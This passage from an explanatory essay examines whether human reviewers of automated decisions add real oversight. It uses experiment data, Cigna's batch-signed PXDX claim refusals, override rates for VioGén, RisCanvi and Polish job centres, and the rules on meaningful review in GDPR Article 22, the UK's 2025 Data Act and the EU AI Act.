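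One group of 108 people had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust them. Participants who could not adjust the estimates chose the model over another person 66% of the time, and those who could adjust them chose it seven percentage points more often. This gain does not show that people would also choose a model over their own judgment more often. Unlike the first group, the people who could adjust the estimates knew they would get the source they wanted only 60% of the time, which may have affected their choices.

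Sele and Chugunova found that participants who could adjust the estimates did so 63% of the time. These participants also felt more confident in their predictions than the other group, but their average error was slightly larger, at 18.0 ranks compared with 17.4.

Participants adjusted the worst estimates less often and by less than the better ones, even though a reviewer is most useful when an estimate is badly wrong. They adjusted 60% of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 ranks from the truth, compared with 64% of the better estimates. When they did make an adjustment, it averaged 9.6 ranks for the worst quarter and 11.3 for the better estimates.

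This may not have been carelessness. Participants had the same nine facts as the model, and a large error probably meant that a pupil had done much better or worse than those facts suggested. Nothing on the screen would have shown this. A doctor who actually reads a file that the program never used is in a better position.

The participants had control themselves and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. They were not being judged by the program, so the seven points don't measure how much someone else's review would reassure a rejected applicant. The accuracy results are more relevant here, because they show that a human can change most of a program's results without improving them. Participants still wanted a human to monitor important automated decisions; their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They had not learned how accurate their own adjustments were,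 so they may have overestimated what a monitor achieves.

### Explaining a decision and answering for it

A reviewer who leaves a refusal unchanged can still explain it and take responsibility for it. Langer, Baum and Laux list both among the reasons people value human involvement. If a doctor reads the whole file, agrees with the program and explains why, the patient can challenge those reasons, even if the doctor never overrides the program.

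However, a signature doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Nick van Terheyden had the names of two Cigna doctors, but the reason he got on appeal made little sense. The second doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without the test that Cigna was refusing to pay for.

The public seems willing to hold a named person responsible. In the drunk driver experiments, participants did not blame the judge less for following an algorithm. But blaming a reviewer is fair only if they had the time and authority to decide differently. If they lacked either, the agency gains legitimacy from having someone to blame, and the reviewer is blamed unfairly.

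### A veto that nobody uses

A rarely used veto may also prevent bad decisions before they reach the reviewer. If the people who write a program's rules know that doctors will reject a certain kind of refusal, they may remove it from the list. The surveillance court's defenders make a similar argument about lawyers who learn what its judges will accept. No study appears to have measured this effect in automated decisions.

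The threat of being overturned deters wrong refusals only if enough patients appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal. Suppose it wrongly refused 100 bills of $350 each, and every patient who appealed won. At that appeal rate, it would pay five of the bills and keep $33,250, less the cost of handling the appeals. Even an outside doctor who decided every appeal correctly would give Cigna little reason to refuse fewer claims, because so few patients would appeal.

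ProPublica's reporting suggests another way review can protect people without any overrides. Processing a medical refusal in the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the PXDX list, said it was cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. The expense of real review therefore discouraged small refusals. That protection disappeared once doctors could sign refusals in batches, although the rules still required a doctor.

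This protection depends on who bears the cost of review. Expensive reviews make refusing less attractive when every refusal needs one, but would make it more attractive if every approval did. Reviewing every refusal also protects claims that an insurer would be right to refuse. Muney defended the list as a cheap way to turn down unnecessary or even harmful care.

### When agreement is the right answer

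The other reply is that a good program leaves little to correct. Langer, Baum and Laux give an example in which DocBot is right about 90% of patients and doctors are right about 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1,000 patients would divide as follows:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **DocBot right** | 720 | 180 |
| **DocBot wrong** | 80 | 20 |

DocBot alone would make 100 mistakes. Doctors who always insisted on their own diagnosis would correct 80 of them but introduce 180 new ones, for a total of 200. For review to reduce mistakes, doctors must correct more than they introduce, so they would have to be more than 2.25 times (180/80) as likely to insist when only they are right as when only DocBot is.

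Suppose cautious doctors insist in 20 of the 80 cases and in five of the 180. They would override DocBot in only 2.5% of all cases, but the number of mistakes would fall from 100 to 85. This review would deserve some credit despite its low override rate. The rate also doesn't reflect how much work the doctors would do, since they would have to examine all 1,000 patients to find those 25 cases.

The example also suggests why real reviewers often disappoint. They need to know when to trust themselves over a program that is usually better than they are. Langer, Baum and Laux report that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate overall, with some promising exceptions. Green cites one, an evaluation of a child welfare program in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the program's errors.

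### Figures from four systems

The available figures for real systems count different things:

| System | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Job centres in Poland | 0.58% changed | Profiles that counsellors changed after the program produced them |
| VioGén, Spain | About 95% kept | Risk scores that police officers left as they were |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | 95% or more in agreement | Assessments in which prison staff chose the algorithm's risk level |
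| PXDX, Cigna | 1.2 seconds | Average time doctors spent on each refused claim |

The Polish figure comes from the labour ministry's own statistics, and the other three are less official. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused a woman will hurt her again. Officials supplied the 95% figure reported in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a *New York Times* investigation published in The Star. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, repeats it, so all three sources may rely on one old count. Spain has since changed the system, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

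Judges reviewed the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed, and the *New York Times* found that the program had rated 55 of them as at negligible or low risk. But about 85% of the women with active cases in November 2024 had low scores. The remaining 15% or so had higher scores, and such women made up 44% of the victims in the reviewed killings, despite getting more protection. This comparison is rough because the killings and the active cases come from different periods, but it suggests that the scores carried some information. To correct the fatal mistakes, officers would have had to pick out a few women from more than 80,000 with low scores, so the killings don't prove that officers should have overridden the program much more often.

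RisCanvi estimates several risks for prisoners in Catalonia, including violent reoffending. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimated in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that staff accept the algorithm's risk level in "95% of cases, if not more". *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* puts the figure at 96.8%, citing Saura and Aragó. Neither figure measures parole decisions, and staff may still release a prisoner labelled high-risk. Staff also enter the answers that produce the score, so they can use their judgment before there is a score to override, as the Polish counsellors did.

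The program's accuracy alone can't justify so much agreement. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an official audit by Dribia Data Research, found that the full version of RisCanvi gave a high-risk label to 28% of prisoners who later reoffended violently and 10% of those who didn't. About 7% of the prisoners in the audit's data reoffended violently. At those rates, about 17% of prisoners with the label would go on to do so.

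A high-risk label only means that the risk is higher than usual, so it isn't wrong just because a prisoner stays out of trouble. But the auditors also trained a newer model on prison records. Compared with the old formula, and at the same rate of false alarms, it would label as high-risk roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the prisoners who later reoffended or caused an incident. So the records contained useful information that the formula missed, and staff who nearly always agreed with the formula could not have been adding much of it. This supports Green's advice to improve the program instead of relying on overrides.

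Cigna's 1.2-second average covers only refusals, and ProPublica could not establish how many flagged claims the doctors approved, so the figure can't be used to estimate the override rate. It is also averaged over batches, so a doctor may not have spent 1.2 seconds looking at any single claim. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

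### Real and token review in law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, an agency cannot avoid this rule by adding a nominal reviewer, because oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". According to Green, the guidance requires the reviewer to have the competence and authority to change the decision and to consider all the relevant information. The test therefore covers both whether reviewers have formal authority and whether they use their discretion.

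Green reports that the European authorities and the UK's data protection regulator also warned that a decision might count as solely automated if its reviewer agrees with the program too often. But none of the documents in Green's survey gives a clear standard for meaningful review or a minimum override rate. A fixed minimum would be a mistake, because reviewers of a very accurate program would have to reject good results to meet it.

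Britain has since written the idea into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also permits solely automated decisions in more cases than before, with safeguards that include a right to human intervention. This gives agencies less reason to add a token reviewer at the start, though people who later ask for a human could still get a token reviewer.

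Prisoners in Catalonia have found it hard to challenge RisCanvi because, according to AlgorithmWatch, judges treat the prison administration as the decision-maker. Alejandro Huergo, a law professor, told the organisation that Article 22 has "a big hole for these cases". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Giving a human the formal power to decide may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22.

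Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

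Article 14 requires that reviewers have the power to reverse a result but sets no minimum time for each case. Langer, Baum and Laux also criticise the Act for treating oversight almost entirely as a way to reduce risk, though the evidence that it does so is weak, and for neglecting explanation and the chance to contest a decision. They argue that an agency should first decide what its reviewers are for, then give them the training and working conditions they need for that purpose. A reviewer who explains decisions needs to understand why the program produced them, while one who catches errors needs information that the program lacks.

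None of these rules appears to require an agency to publish its override rate. Green's alternative would come closer. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to publish a report justifying its use, with evidence that any human review improves the results. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. The agency would also have to keep monitoring how its staff used the algorithm, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

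Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report how they intend to use a technology, and the council discusses the report in public before voting. Because one vote covers a system that may decide thousands of cases, councillors can spend far longer on it than a reviewer can on each file. They could still approve reports as casually as Cigna's doctors reportedly signed refusals.
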